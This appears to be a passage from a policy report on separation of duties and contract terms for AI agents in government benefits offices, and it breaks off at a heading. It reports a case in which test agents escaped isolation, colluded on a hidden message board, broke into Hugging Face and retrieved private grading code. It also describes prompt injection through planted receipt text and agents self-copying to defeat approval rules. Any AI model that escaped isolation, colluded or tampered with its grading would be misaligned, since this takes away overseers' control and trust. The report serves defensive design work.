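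A company can guard against this by requiring two people to approve any change to the training data, the training code or the standing instructions, and by keeping a permanent record of what went into each version of the model. The people who train a model should not also decide whether it has passed its tests. These are ordinary uses of separation of duties, but an agency can't set them up itself, so it has to ask for them in the contract and find some way to check that they are in place.

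Theft is the other danger. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could study the model for weaknesses or run it without the vendor's filters. The October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer concerned recorded conversations rather than weights. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the criminal complaint, which says that OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30 in a San Francisco conference room that executives use. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company thinks it had been there for about two days.

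The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and, according to the complaint, was not authorized to enter the room. Cameras allegedly recorded him near it several times. He had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. On October 5, he allegedly entered the room and seemed to look behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in his bag. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty.

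OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But the Justice Department says the room is regularly used to discuss the company's research and its dealings with governments. If the allegations are true, limits on computer accounts would not have prevented the recording, because the engineer only needed to enter the room. The cameras and the tool's records helped afterward, as the recording of the Akhters did.

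### The cost in staff and speed

Vendors object that clearances and monitoring shrink the pool of skilled people and slow down repairs. Microsoft's escort program is good evidence for the first claim. The company developed it to get around the Pentagon's citizenship rule, and often chose escorts because they already had clearances. The escorts lacked the skills of the people the rule kept out.

Under the new rule on qualified escorts, Microsoft may save little by keeping the engineer abroad, because someone who understands a system well enough to supervise its repair could often do the repair. The Pentagon will presumably pay more for its cloud services as a result. A citizenship rule would affect AI companies even more, since many of their researchers are foreign citizens. Keeping those researchers away from the models could make the models worse, including for security work.

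This is a strong argument against requiring a clearance for everyone who trains a commercial model, but a much weaker one against the other controls. Opexus could have closed Muneeb Akhter's account on time, or required a second person to approve deletions, without hiring different people or delaying repairs. A model's developers already test each version for days or weeks, so requiring a second person to approve changes to the training data should rarely delay a release.

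Repairs are harder, because a broken system can't always wait. Suppose the benefits office's payment software fails at 2 a.m. on the day it is due to pay 300,000 households, and the official who approves support sessions is asleep. The office can agree in advance that one engineer may access the system without approval in an emergency, while the system records everything and a second engineer reviews the record the next morning. It should limit the first engineer to actions that are easy to undo if that person turns out to be careless or dishonest, such as restarting a server or restoring yesterday's version. Deleting a database or changing families' bank details can wait until someone else is available.

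## Whether AI agents can be held to separate duties

An agency can hold an AI agent to separate duties if a person or a simple, fixed program approves the agent's work. The evidence that this separation holds is much weaker when the approver is a second AI agent, but that arrangement is cheaper, and offices with backlogs will be tempted to use it.

Only some of the controls on vendors' engineers work on agents. An agency can give an agent a login that expires in two hours and record everything it does. But the agency can't check an agent's references or deter it with the threat of prison, and may be running 500 copies of it.

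### Why agents strain access rules

Agents usually act with permissions that belong to someone else. At a benefits office, an agent might use the login of the caseworker who started it, and the logs would then show that caseworker opening 4,000 files overnight. If every copy of the agent shares one service account instead, the logs show what the account did but not which copy did it or for whom. The access system therefore can't separate the agent's duties from the caseworker's in the first case, or one copy's duties from another's in the second.

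Agents also choose their own steps. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare them with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and lists the permissions it needs, and anyone with the code can check the list. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may need different permissions. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one item in a software project and then to summarize the item. The agent needs to write in a single comment box for the first task but not for the second. An office that sets an agent's permissions once, at installation, has to cover every task the agent might get.

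Text can also mislead an agent. A claimant could hide an instruction in a rent receipt that the agent has to read to do its job, an attack known as prompt injection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that may inform a decision from permission to act. For example, a receipt can show that the rent is $900 but can't authorize a payment. A clerk knows this, but a model receives the receipt and its own instructions as one stream of text. Training helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model acting as a guard correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

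An agent can also keep working after its permission to do so has ended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", helper agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. If the office stops its main agent because of a suspected fraud, the helpers that agent started may continue drafting payments.

### The formal rule and how agents get around it

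The classic rule for separating duties uses a list of conflicting role pairs, such as preparing and approving a payment.

*For every subject s and every pair (r₁, r₂) in C, s may not hold both r₁ and r₂.*

A subject is anything that can hold a permission, including a person or a program. A looser version of separation of duties applies to each transaction, so a supervisor may prepare some payments and approve others but may never do both for the same payment.

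Separation of duties works well for people because a caseworker can't become two caseworkers, but an agent can start a second copy of itself under a new name. If the first copy prepares a payment and the second approves it, no single identity holds both roles, so the office has followed the rule even though one program controlled the whole payment.

Separation of duties can fail even when the two agents aren't copies of each other. An agent without permission to release payments may only need to ask one that has it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says language models are particularly prone to complying with such requests, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt.

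An agency can close the gap by tracing each agent's permissions to the person or company on whose authority the agent acts.

*If s holds r₁, t holds r₂ and (r₁, r₂) is in C, then o(s) and o(t) must differ.*

Under this version, a caseworker who starts both agents has broken the rule. The office still has to decide what counts as the source. If it fears a dishonest caseworker, it should treat the person who gave the instructions as the source. If it fears a break-in at the vendor, it should treat the company that runs the agents as the source, so two agents from the same vendor count as one.

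Tracing requires good records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that hands on a task records the handover in a permanent chain and passes on only some of its own permissions. If the drafting agent gives a helper a lease to read, the helper can read that lease but can't save a draft, even if text in the lease hijacks it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes other possible limits, such as a maximum number of handovers, an expiry time, or a requirement that two of three supervisors agree. In the system described in *L3M* (2026), an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself.

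An agent's influence is harder to limit than its permissions. Suppose the drafting agent can't approve anything but writes case notes that the approving agent reads. It can write in those notes that a supervisor has already verified the family's income. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. Each agent's real reach is then its own permissions plus those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows.

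In a large system, arrows would connect nearly everything, so Parisel keeps only those that score above a chosen threshold. The score depends on how far apart the agents' permissions are on the organization's chart of systems. Two systems that meet only at the top of the chart score 1/2, two that meet one level down score 1/8, and sensitivity can at most double either score. With a threshold of 0.3, the office would keep an arrow between agents that span the claims files and the bank-transfer system, if those two systems meet only at the top. It would drop an arrow between two agents that work only within the claims division. The method shows where agents could combine their powers, but it can't predict whether they will.

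### A gate outside the model

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents and tests a system designed on the assumption that the agent itself is the attacker, perhaps because someone has hijacked it. The system divides every action among four roles.

1. A planner drafts the action.
2. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
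3. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
4. An auditor reviews the records on a schedule.

The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, and the agent can't edit the program, its rules or the log. The gate doesn't interpret language, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

Each approval covers one exact file and works once. At the benefits office, an equivalent approval would cover a payment of $740 to one bank account, and it would become void if anyone changed a digit or tried to use it twice. Jing added both features after tests showed that one early version let the agent swap the file after approval and another let it reuse an old approval.

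The tests consisted of 313 cases on a Windows computer: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions in disguise, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals, and 32 deliberate faults to see whether the system failed safely. Five of the disguised actions could never have run, so the main results cover the other 117.

| Setup | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks blocked |
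| --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| A simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles plus a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

Separating the roles stopped about two-thirds of the attacks. The sandbox, which used the operating system to limit what a program could access, stopped most of the rest. An agency that bought the four roles without the sandbox would get much less protection than the headline figure.

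The last row relies partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. That is very close to the simulated rate, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. So the overall rate seems believable, but the simulation is a poor guide to which attacks will get through. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox blocked such deletions only on the drive where the agent worked.

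The system also did worse on a separate measure of wrongly allowed actions, which seems to cover the 74 openly dangerous ones. It failed on 23% of them, including any that the gate would have referred to a human. Jing counts these referrals as permission, assuming that an agent working alone will approve its own requests.

Six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11%) failed, all because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so better configuration might prevent some of these failures. The tasks were file operations and commands, so the benefits office can't use the 11% to estimate how many housing claims it would have to process by hand.

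Jing also tested a much simpler safeguard, giving three commercial models a written instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. In a sample of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 permitted 90%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra all of them. These figures overstate the failures because they again count a request for approval as permission, and GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its decisions. The models would have done better with a human there to answer. They were also inconsistent, which is harder to attribute to the scoring. When a model judged the same case five times, all five answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

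The auditor lost about 10% of the records when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31% when eight did. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, which made each entry about four and a half times slower to write. An office running hundreds of agents should test its log under a realistic load before relying on it to investigate fraud.

Jing did not test agents that work together against the controls. The gate also handles only matters that fixed rules can settle. It could block a payment to an unlisted bank account, but it couldn't detect a forged rent receipt.

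### Permissions that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports even lower attack rates with a system that draws up a new list of permissions for each task. An AI model reads the user's request and writes the list. For the benefits office, the list might let the agent read one family's file and save a draft to that family's claim. An ordinary program then checks every action against the list and blocks anything that isn't on it.

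Partway through, the agent may need something else, such as a second tenant's file. The model can then propose a new list of allowed actions, which another program compares with the old one. The new list takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other list needs approval, so a hijacked model can't expand its own access unnoticed.

The researchers tested Progent on two standard collections of prompt-injection attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

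Both results come from runs that approved every wider list automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a human reviewed the first list and each later expansion, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have had time to read them. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that was already harder to fool, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

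The attackers in the Progent tests could only plant misleading text that the agent might obey, whereas Jing's agent tried to defeat the controls itself. These numbers therefore don't show that Progent is safer than Jing's system.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a payment system. An attacker who files 100 false applications, each with an independent 1% chance of working, has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The office would have to limit the damage from a single success.

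The researchers also tried Progent on a team of seven agents, including one that handled banking. All seven worked for the same user, so the researchers gave the team a single list of permissions, in effect tracing them back to that user. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Progent checks only the actions an agent takes through its tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's written answers, and Progent's developers acknowledge this. The gap matters for separation of duties because a drafting agent with very narrow permissions can still give the supervisor a misleading summary, which may lead the supervisor to approve the payment.

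### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Someone has to judge whether each claim is correct, and an office short of supervisors may give that job to a second agent. How much the second agent helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the drafting agent prepares 10,000 payments and gets 200 of them wrong. An independent checker that misses 5% of errors lets 10 wrong payments through. A checker built on the same model might miss 60% of them, because whatever confused the first copy is likely to confuse the second, and 120 wrong payments would go out. Adding a third copy would help little if it shares the same blind spots. (These rates are invented to show the arithmetic.)

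The office could easily miss the difference when it buys the system. If it tests the checker on mistakes its own staff made up, the checker might catch 95% of them and look excellent. The test has to use mistakes the drafting agent really made.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an automated checker a different prompt, persona or model so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. A different model should help most, since a new prompt can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

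But different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

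*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is different from the 60% miss rate in the example. Suppose a second company's model recalculates the 200 wrong payments and also gets 100 of them wrong. If both models give the same wrong amount for 60 of those, comparing their answers would reveal 140 errors and miss 60. The number missed could be lower, because a dollar amount can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Buying the checker from another vendor is still worthwhile, but it doesn't make the checker independent.

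A human can estimate how much two agents' errors overlap by checking a random sample of the payments on which they agree. With the same-model checker, 120 of the 9,920 payments that pass are wrong, so a sample of 500 should contain about six errors. With the independent checker, a sample of the same size would usually contain one or none. An office that reviews only the disagreements would never see these errors.

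### The Hugging Face break-in

Separation of duties also assumes that the parties will find it hard to collude. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

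According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five of the agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved its private grading code. At the benefits office, this would be like caseworkers getting into the auditor's files and rewriting the audit.

The incident is weak evidence about how often office agents would collude, because these agents were in a hacking exercise. An agent that compares rent receipts with tax records has a very different task and should have far fewer tools. The incident is stronger evidence that isolation can fail, since OpenAI knows its agents better than any agency does and they still found a way to communicate. Before an agency relies on keeping two agents apart, it should try to pass a message between them, including through shared folders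 and case notes.

### What governments advise

The most detailed government advice on agents is the guidance that CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies released on May 1. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, which would end the problem of shared accounts. They also say that systems should refuse any agent that isn't on an approved list. When one agent delegates work to another, they want the permission to expire and the system to record the chain of grants.

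The agencies also want systems to check permissions at every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer support system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool inside it, and the agent keeps relying on the old approvals to run sensitive account-management functions. The attacker can then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organization has not separated them well.

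The guidance requires the people who design or run a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Without this rule, an agent at the benefits office could classify its own payments as routine and never have to wait for a supervisor.

The agencies recommend having redundant agents check each other's outputs, which protects against a malfunction in one agent better than against a mistake that all of them share. They also acknowledge that dividing the work can make errors harder to trace. If several agents contribute to a wrong payment and each keeps only a partial log, investigators may struggle to work out which one caused it.

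NIST had not finished its control sets for agents as of October, but its existing catalog of controls includes dual authorization, which requires two authorized individuals to approve a sensitive action. NIST leaves this control out of the standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it applies only if an agency adds it.

The benefits office could have a supervisor approve every payment an agent drafts and a payments officer release the money. A fixed program could first reject any payment above a set limit or to a recently changed bank account, and a second company's model could flag drafts whose amounts differ from its own calculations. The supervisor would then have fewer claims to read closely. But the office would have to monitor how long each approval takes, because a supervisor who approves 400 payments with one click isn't checking them.

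## How contracts divide duties between agencies, operators and model developers

A benefits office can decide who releases a payment, but it can't watch what happens on a vendor's servers. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, nobody at the office would know if an engineer read a family's file or the vendor added it to its training data. The office has to rely on the vendor's promises in the contract, and on its right to end the contract or recover money if the vendor breaks them.

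Agencies have mostly bought AI on the vendors' usual terms. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, explains that these terms typically let a provider keep information about how customers use its product and apply what it learns to the products it sells to others. In 2026, GSA wrote its own standard terms in contract clause 552.239-7001. It published drafts in March and June and, after many objections from contractors, issued a final version at the end of September.

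### Who the contract binds

A contract binds the parties that sign it. Suppose the office buys its agent from a small reseller that holds a GSA contract. The reseller gets the application from a software company, which uses a model that a cloud company runs under license from the developer. If one of the developer's engineers reads a family's file without permission, the office can hold the reseller to its promises, but it has no direct contractual relationship, or "privity", with the developer. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that some AI providers have no such relationship with the government and may be unaware that a federal contractor relies on their products.

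The usual solution is a "flowdown", in which the reseller copies the government's terms into its contract with the software company, which copies them into its own contracts, and so on up to the developer. This fails if any company in the chain refuses. Ramsden and Loring (2026) write in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* that the major AI providers' standard terms almost certainly conflict with parts of GSA's clause. A reseller with 20 employees is unlikely to get one of the world's largest companies to rewrite its terms, so it must either give up the sale or promise the office something it may be unable to deliver.

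### The budget office's rules

The White House budget office's 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to settle in each contract who owns the data and other intellectual property, and to bar unapproved training on nonpublic agency data. The memo binds agencies, so vendors have to follow these terms only once an agency writes them into a contract. GSA's clause adds such terms to many purchases at once.

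A July 2025 presidential order also requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and political neutrality. That December, guidance from the budget office added transparency, documentation and disclosure duties for AI contractors (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

Contractors have cited M-25-22 to criticize GSA's proposed clause. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quotes the memo's instruction to give vendors "clear and specific requirements" and argues that undefined terms in the June draft made the requirements unclear.

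### The March and June drafts

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI system, while the June draft covered only large language models that process government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two drafts in the most detail.

| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft |
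| --- | --- | --- |
| Use rights | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work described in the contract or order |
| Training on government data | Banned | Banned, as is selling the data or passing it to unauthorized parties |
| Vendor staff's access to data | Only when strictly necessary, with each access logged and visible to the government | Automated controls that keep staff from seeing the data |
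| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates | The same, plus 72 hours to report a supplier known to be breaking the terms |
| Portability | Tools to export all government data in open formats | Largely unchanged |
| Termination for breaking the "unbiased AI" rules | Contractor pays reasonable shutdown costs, with no limit | Contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a cap |

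The March wording gave agencies use rights about as broad as those in the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy. An agency that bought a model to compare rent receipts could have used it to look for immigration violations, regardless of the vendor's usage policy. Under the June draft, the agency would have needed an order that covered looking for immigration violations.

The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Lawyers disagree about whether the June version kept this ban. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed, and Ramsden and Loring also treat it as still there, but Pullin and colleagues report that GSA removed it. Pullin and colleagues are probably right, because the March ban was part of the government's license to use the system, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding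 of Data* lists no similar license right for June.

The ban would have had less effect than it seemed, because GSA specified that vendors did not have to retrain a model or change its weights. A vendor might have had to turn off a filter that blocked requests, but refusals that came from training, like those the CDC encountered, could have continued.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is longer than the 15 minutes that FedRAMP now allows for some of them, though the March draft gave FedRAMP's procedures priority where the two conflicted. The 72 hours also start only when someone discovers the incident, which took 11 months at OPM.

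The June draft's limits on staff access were stricter than the March draft's but harder to carry out. It called for processing that keeps government data unreadable to the vendor's staff, which is difficult while a model is working on the text. It also called for audit logs that record processing without capturing the data. Such logs protect families' privacy but would hamper an investigation. If a hidden instruction in a rent receipt misled the agent, the vendor's log might record that the agent opened a file at 2:14 p.m. but not include the instruction. The office would have to keep its own copy of what the agent read.

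GSA's June draft was most useful on new versions of a model. It required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before replacing or materially changing a model, whereas FedRAMP accepts notice after the fact. It also required access to the new model alongside the old one for an evaluation period. These terms would have given the benefits office time to compare the two on old housing claims.

### Four roles in one purchase

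The June draft named four roles in the supply of an AI system and set separate flowdown terms for each. At the benefits office, four companies might fill these roles. The last column gives the duty each company is best placed to perform, judging by what it controls.

| Role | What the company does for the office | Duty it is best placed to perform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the model | Warn that a new version behaves differently |
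| System operator | Runs the model on its servers | Keep its staff out of the claims files and report break-ins |
| System integrator | Writes the model's standing instructions and connects it to tax and rent records | Make sure the instructions and records don't skew the results |
| Service provider | Gives caseworkers the finished application | Let the office export its files |

Suppose the agent starts rejecting handwritten rent receipts. The developer may have released a new version, the integrator may have changed an instruction, or the service provider may have altered how the application scans documents. The office can't easily tell which, and under the June draft it wouldn't have to. It could complain to the reseller, which, as prime contractor, would have to oversee all four companies. The reseller would also have to either pass the terms on to them or get signed statements that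 they had complied, though the reliability of those statements would depend on the companies that signed them.

Letson and colleagues note that if one company fills several roles, the terms for each role would apply to it. If the office bought directly from a company that trains its own model, hosts it and sells the application, that company would be the developer, operator, service provider and prime contractor. The office would know which company was responsible for a failure, but that company would have to report its own violations, and no other firm in the chain would be able to notice them. If four separate companies held these roles, they might blame each other for a bad release, but they would have a reason to look for the cause.

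The office could also end up doing the integrator's work. If its own IT staff write the instructions that make the agent reject handwritten receipts, no vendor has breached its contract.

### Which companies should carry the duties

Contractors objected most to being held responsible for companies they don't control. The Coalition said that most of its members configure or use other companies' models, so they can't stop a model provider's staff from reading prompts. They also can't make a provider reveal whether it has adjusted a model to comply with foreign law, which the June draft required contractors to disclose within 30 days of winning a contract. The Coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors when a provider refuses to cooperate.

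Excusing the reseller if the developer refused the terms would be fairer to the reseller but worse for the office. The developer would not have agreed to them either, so nobody would owe the office the protection it thought it had bought. Holding the reseller responsible at least gives it a reason to choose a developer that will sign.

Trade groups and companies also disagreed about who should have the duties instead. BSA, which represents business software companies, wanted the clause limited to model developers, with service providers exempt unless they build and run custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which releases open models of its own, wanted almost the reverse. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs, as quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Each proposal would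 have moved work away from those who made it, but Nvidia's has a good argument behind it, because a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may never learn that the benefits office uses them. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, also called the flowdown terms for such developers unworkable.

### The final clause

GSA mostly agreed with Nvidia. It removed the four roles and now requires contractors to pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data and help design, develop, deploy or run the AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

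This works well for protecting data, since a developer that never receives a family's file can't leak it, but less well for controlling the model's behavior. A developer that hands its weights to a cloud company and never sees a prompt appears to have no duties to the office under the clause, even though its training determines how the model treats a missing receipt. Contractors must still report within seven days a change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. But that duty falls on the reseller, and the developer is more likely to know about the change. The office would do better to use the government's right to run its own automated tests on the model, which GSA kept in all three versions.

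The final clause allows more access than the June draft. Companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This is ordinary least privilege, and it is easier to follow than a total ban, but the office will have to ask each company what it considers necessary.

GSA also changed which purchases the clause covers. The June draft exempted models built into common products such as word processors, while the final version expressly covers AI-enabled document tools. That closes a gap, because a caseworker can paste a family's file into a word processor's AI assistant as easily as into a chatbot.

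GSA's final clause may open a larger gap, because it generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses internally and never delivers to the government. A consulting firm hired to study the office's backlog could apparently put 5,000 claims through its own chatbot without triggering the clause, unless the contracting officer had specified otherwise. Other confidentiality rules might still forbid it.

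Prime contractors are still responsible for carrying out the clause, and they must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. Will presents this as a tougher standard than the "due diligence" GSA asked for in June. Wiley's lawyers describe it as best efforts to conduct due diligence, a reading that could excuse a contractor that tried hard and got no answers from a developer. Contractors and agencies will probably argue about which reading applies after the first serious failure.

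The government can now suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor fixed a performance problem. GSA capped a contractor's shutdown costs after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

GSA replaced most of the "unbiased AI" language with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but it kept the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". The right to suspend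 a model at any time would make such pressure easier.

### What a vendor learns without reading a file

A vendor that promises not to train on an agency's data can still learn a lot from the agency's behavior. If a benefits office's agent suddenly takes three times as long to process claims from one county, someone who sees only the processing times could guess that the office has begun a fraud investigation there. Tillipman calls such traces "data dust". The drafts protected these traces only if they revealed "government usage context", a term that GSA had not defined.

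Tillipman proposed asking whether the information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether the records together reveal this even if no single record does. GSA's final definition is very similar. Under it, the county's processing times would probably count as government data, so the vendor could not use them to plan its sales.

The definition doesn't specify who applies it. Tillipman pointed out that under the June draft, the contractor would classify each record first, inside its own systems, without having to note what it excluded or why. The office can't challenge exclusions it doesn't know about. An agency could reduce this problem by asking in its order which usage records the vendor keeps, for how long, and which teams can see them. Tillipman also suggested separating the staff who support the government from those who improve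 the commercial product, so that a vendor accused of misusing what it learned could show that its product team never had the records.

### Where the clause applies

GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", a standing departure from its purchasing regulation that takes effect without a full rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. GSA has promised another round of public comment for that rule but has not set a date. GSA also planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in a November 6 update.

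The clause governs GSA's contracts, which many agencies use, but an agency that buys AI under its own contract has to write equivalent terms. Tillipman expects other agencies to copy GSA's wording. If they do, their contracts also won't address developers that never handle the data. An agency that cares how a model decides claims should therefore use its own order to ask for notice of new versions and time to test them.

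## Sole-source deals, free offers and the cost of changing vendors

An agency can ask a vendor for notice of new models and time to test them, but the vendor has less reason to agree if the agency can't easily buy from anyone else. The agency's bargaining power depends on how quickly it could change vendors and what the change would cost.

US law tries to preserve that power by making suppliers compete for contracts, but an agency can still come to depend on one supplier later. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025 and still came to rely on one of them, Anthropic, for its most advanced AI on classified networks. The Pentagon's 2026 decision to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, is the best public test so far of what changing AI vendors involves.

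### When an agency can skip competition

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to let every qualified supplier compete. It allows seven exceptions. An agency buying AI would most likely use the one for needs that only one supplier can meet, or the one for needs so urgent that waiting would seriously harm the government. Officials have to justify a sole-source contract in writing, and they can't cite their own poor planning as the reason. They usually have to publish the justification, and larger contracts need approval from more senior officials.

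Dependence on a vendor can become a legal reason to skip competition. The law lets an agency stay with the original supplier of a major system or highly specialized equipment if a change would waste a lot of money or cause unacceptable delay. Suppose the benefits office has spent $3 million connecting its agent to tax and rent records, and a new vendor would have to redo most of that work. The office could cite the repeated expense as a reason to keep its current vendor. A rival could dispute that a claims agent is "highly specialized", but the office's argument gets stronger each year it fails to prepare an alternative.

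The military can avoid most of these rules by signing a prototype agreement, which Congress designed for testing new technology. The Pentagon must seek competition for the prototype where practicable. If it did and the prototype succeeds, it can often give the same company the production contract without competing it again. The four 2025 awards were prototype agreements. They went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and were worth up to $200 million each, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide* reports that the Government Accountability Office has found such agreements offer less accountability and transparency than standard contracts.

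Civilian agencies can reach a similar result through GSA's government-wide OneGov discounts. GSA negotiates a price with a vendor and adds the product to its purchasing schedule. For a small order, normally up to $15,000, an agency can pick any supplier on the schedule without comparing offers, so a $1 order qualifies. By the time the price rises enough to require a comparison, the agency's staff may have used the product for a year.

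### The $1 offers

GSA (2025) announced the first of these AI deals on August 6, offering ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. The previous contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1. Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* reported a third deal that month, for Google's Gemini. In the autumn, xAI made an offer at 42 cents and Perplexity made one at 25 cents.

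GSA's current price list shows how the three largest offers have changed. (Vendors measure usage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

| Product | Price in 2025 | Latest terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency, until September 30, 2026 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | A nominal $1, later extended to October 31, 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
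| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency, through 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

The offers were valuable to agencies that wanted to experiment. An agency with 2,000 employees could give all of them ChatGPT for $1 instead of $382,000 a year.

GSA's estimate of the total savings is probably much too high. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports GSA's claim that OneGov's AI tools saved $1.4 billion and reached about 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, or about two ChatGPT subscriptions at the old price, and few agencies would have bought two subscriptions for everyone.

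OpenAI's new discount lasts 27 months, which gives agencies time to plan. But unless the contract fixes the base price, OpenAI could raise an agency's bill by raising its commercial rates. Usage charges also make agents much more expensive than occasional questions to a chatbot. If the benefits office's agent uses 20,000 tokens to check each of 300,000 monthly payments, and the vendor normally charges $5 per million tokens, the office would pay $15,000 a month after a 50% discount.

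An agency that finds this too expensive can in principle change vendors. But FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* warned in August that "behavioral dependency" might keep federal workers using the products they had learned.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

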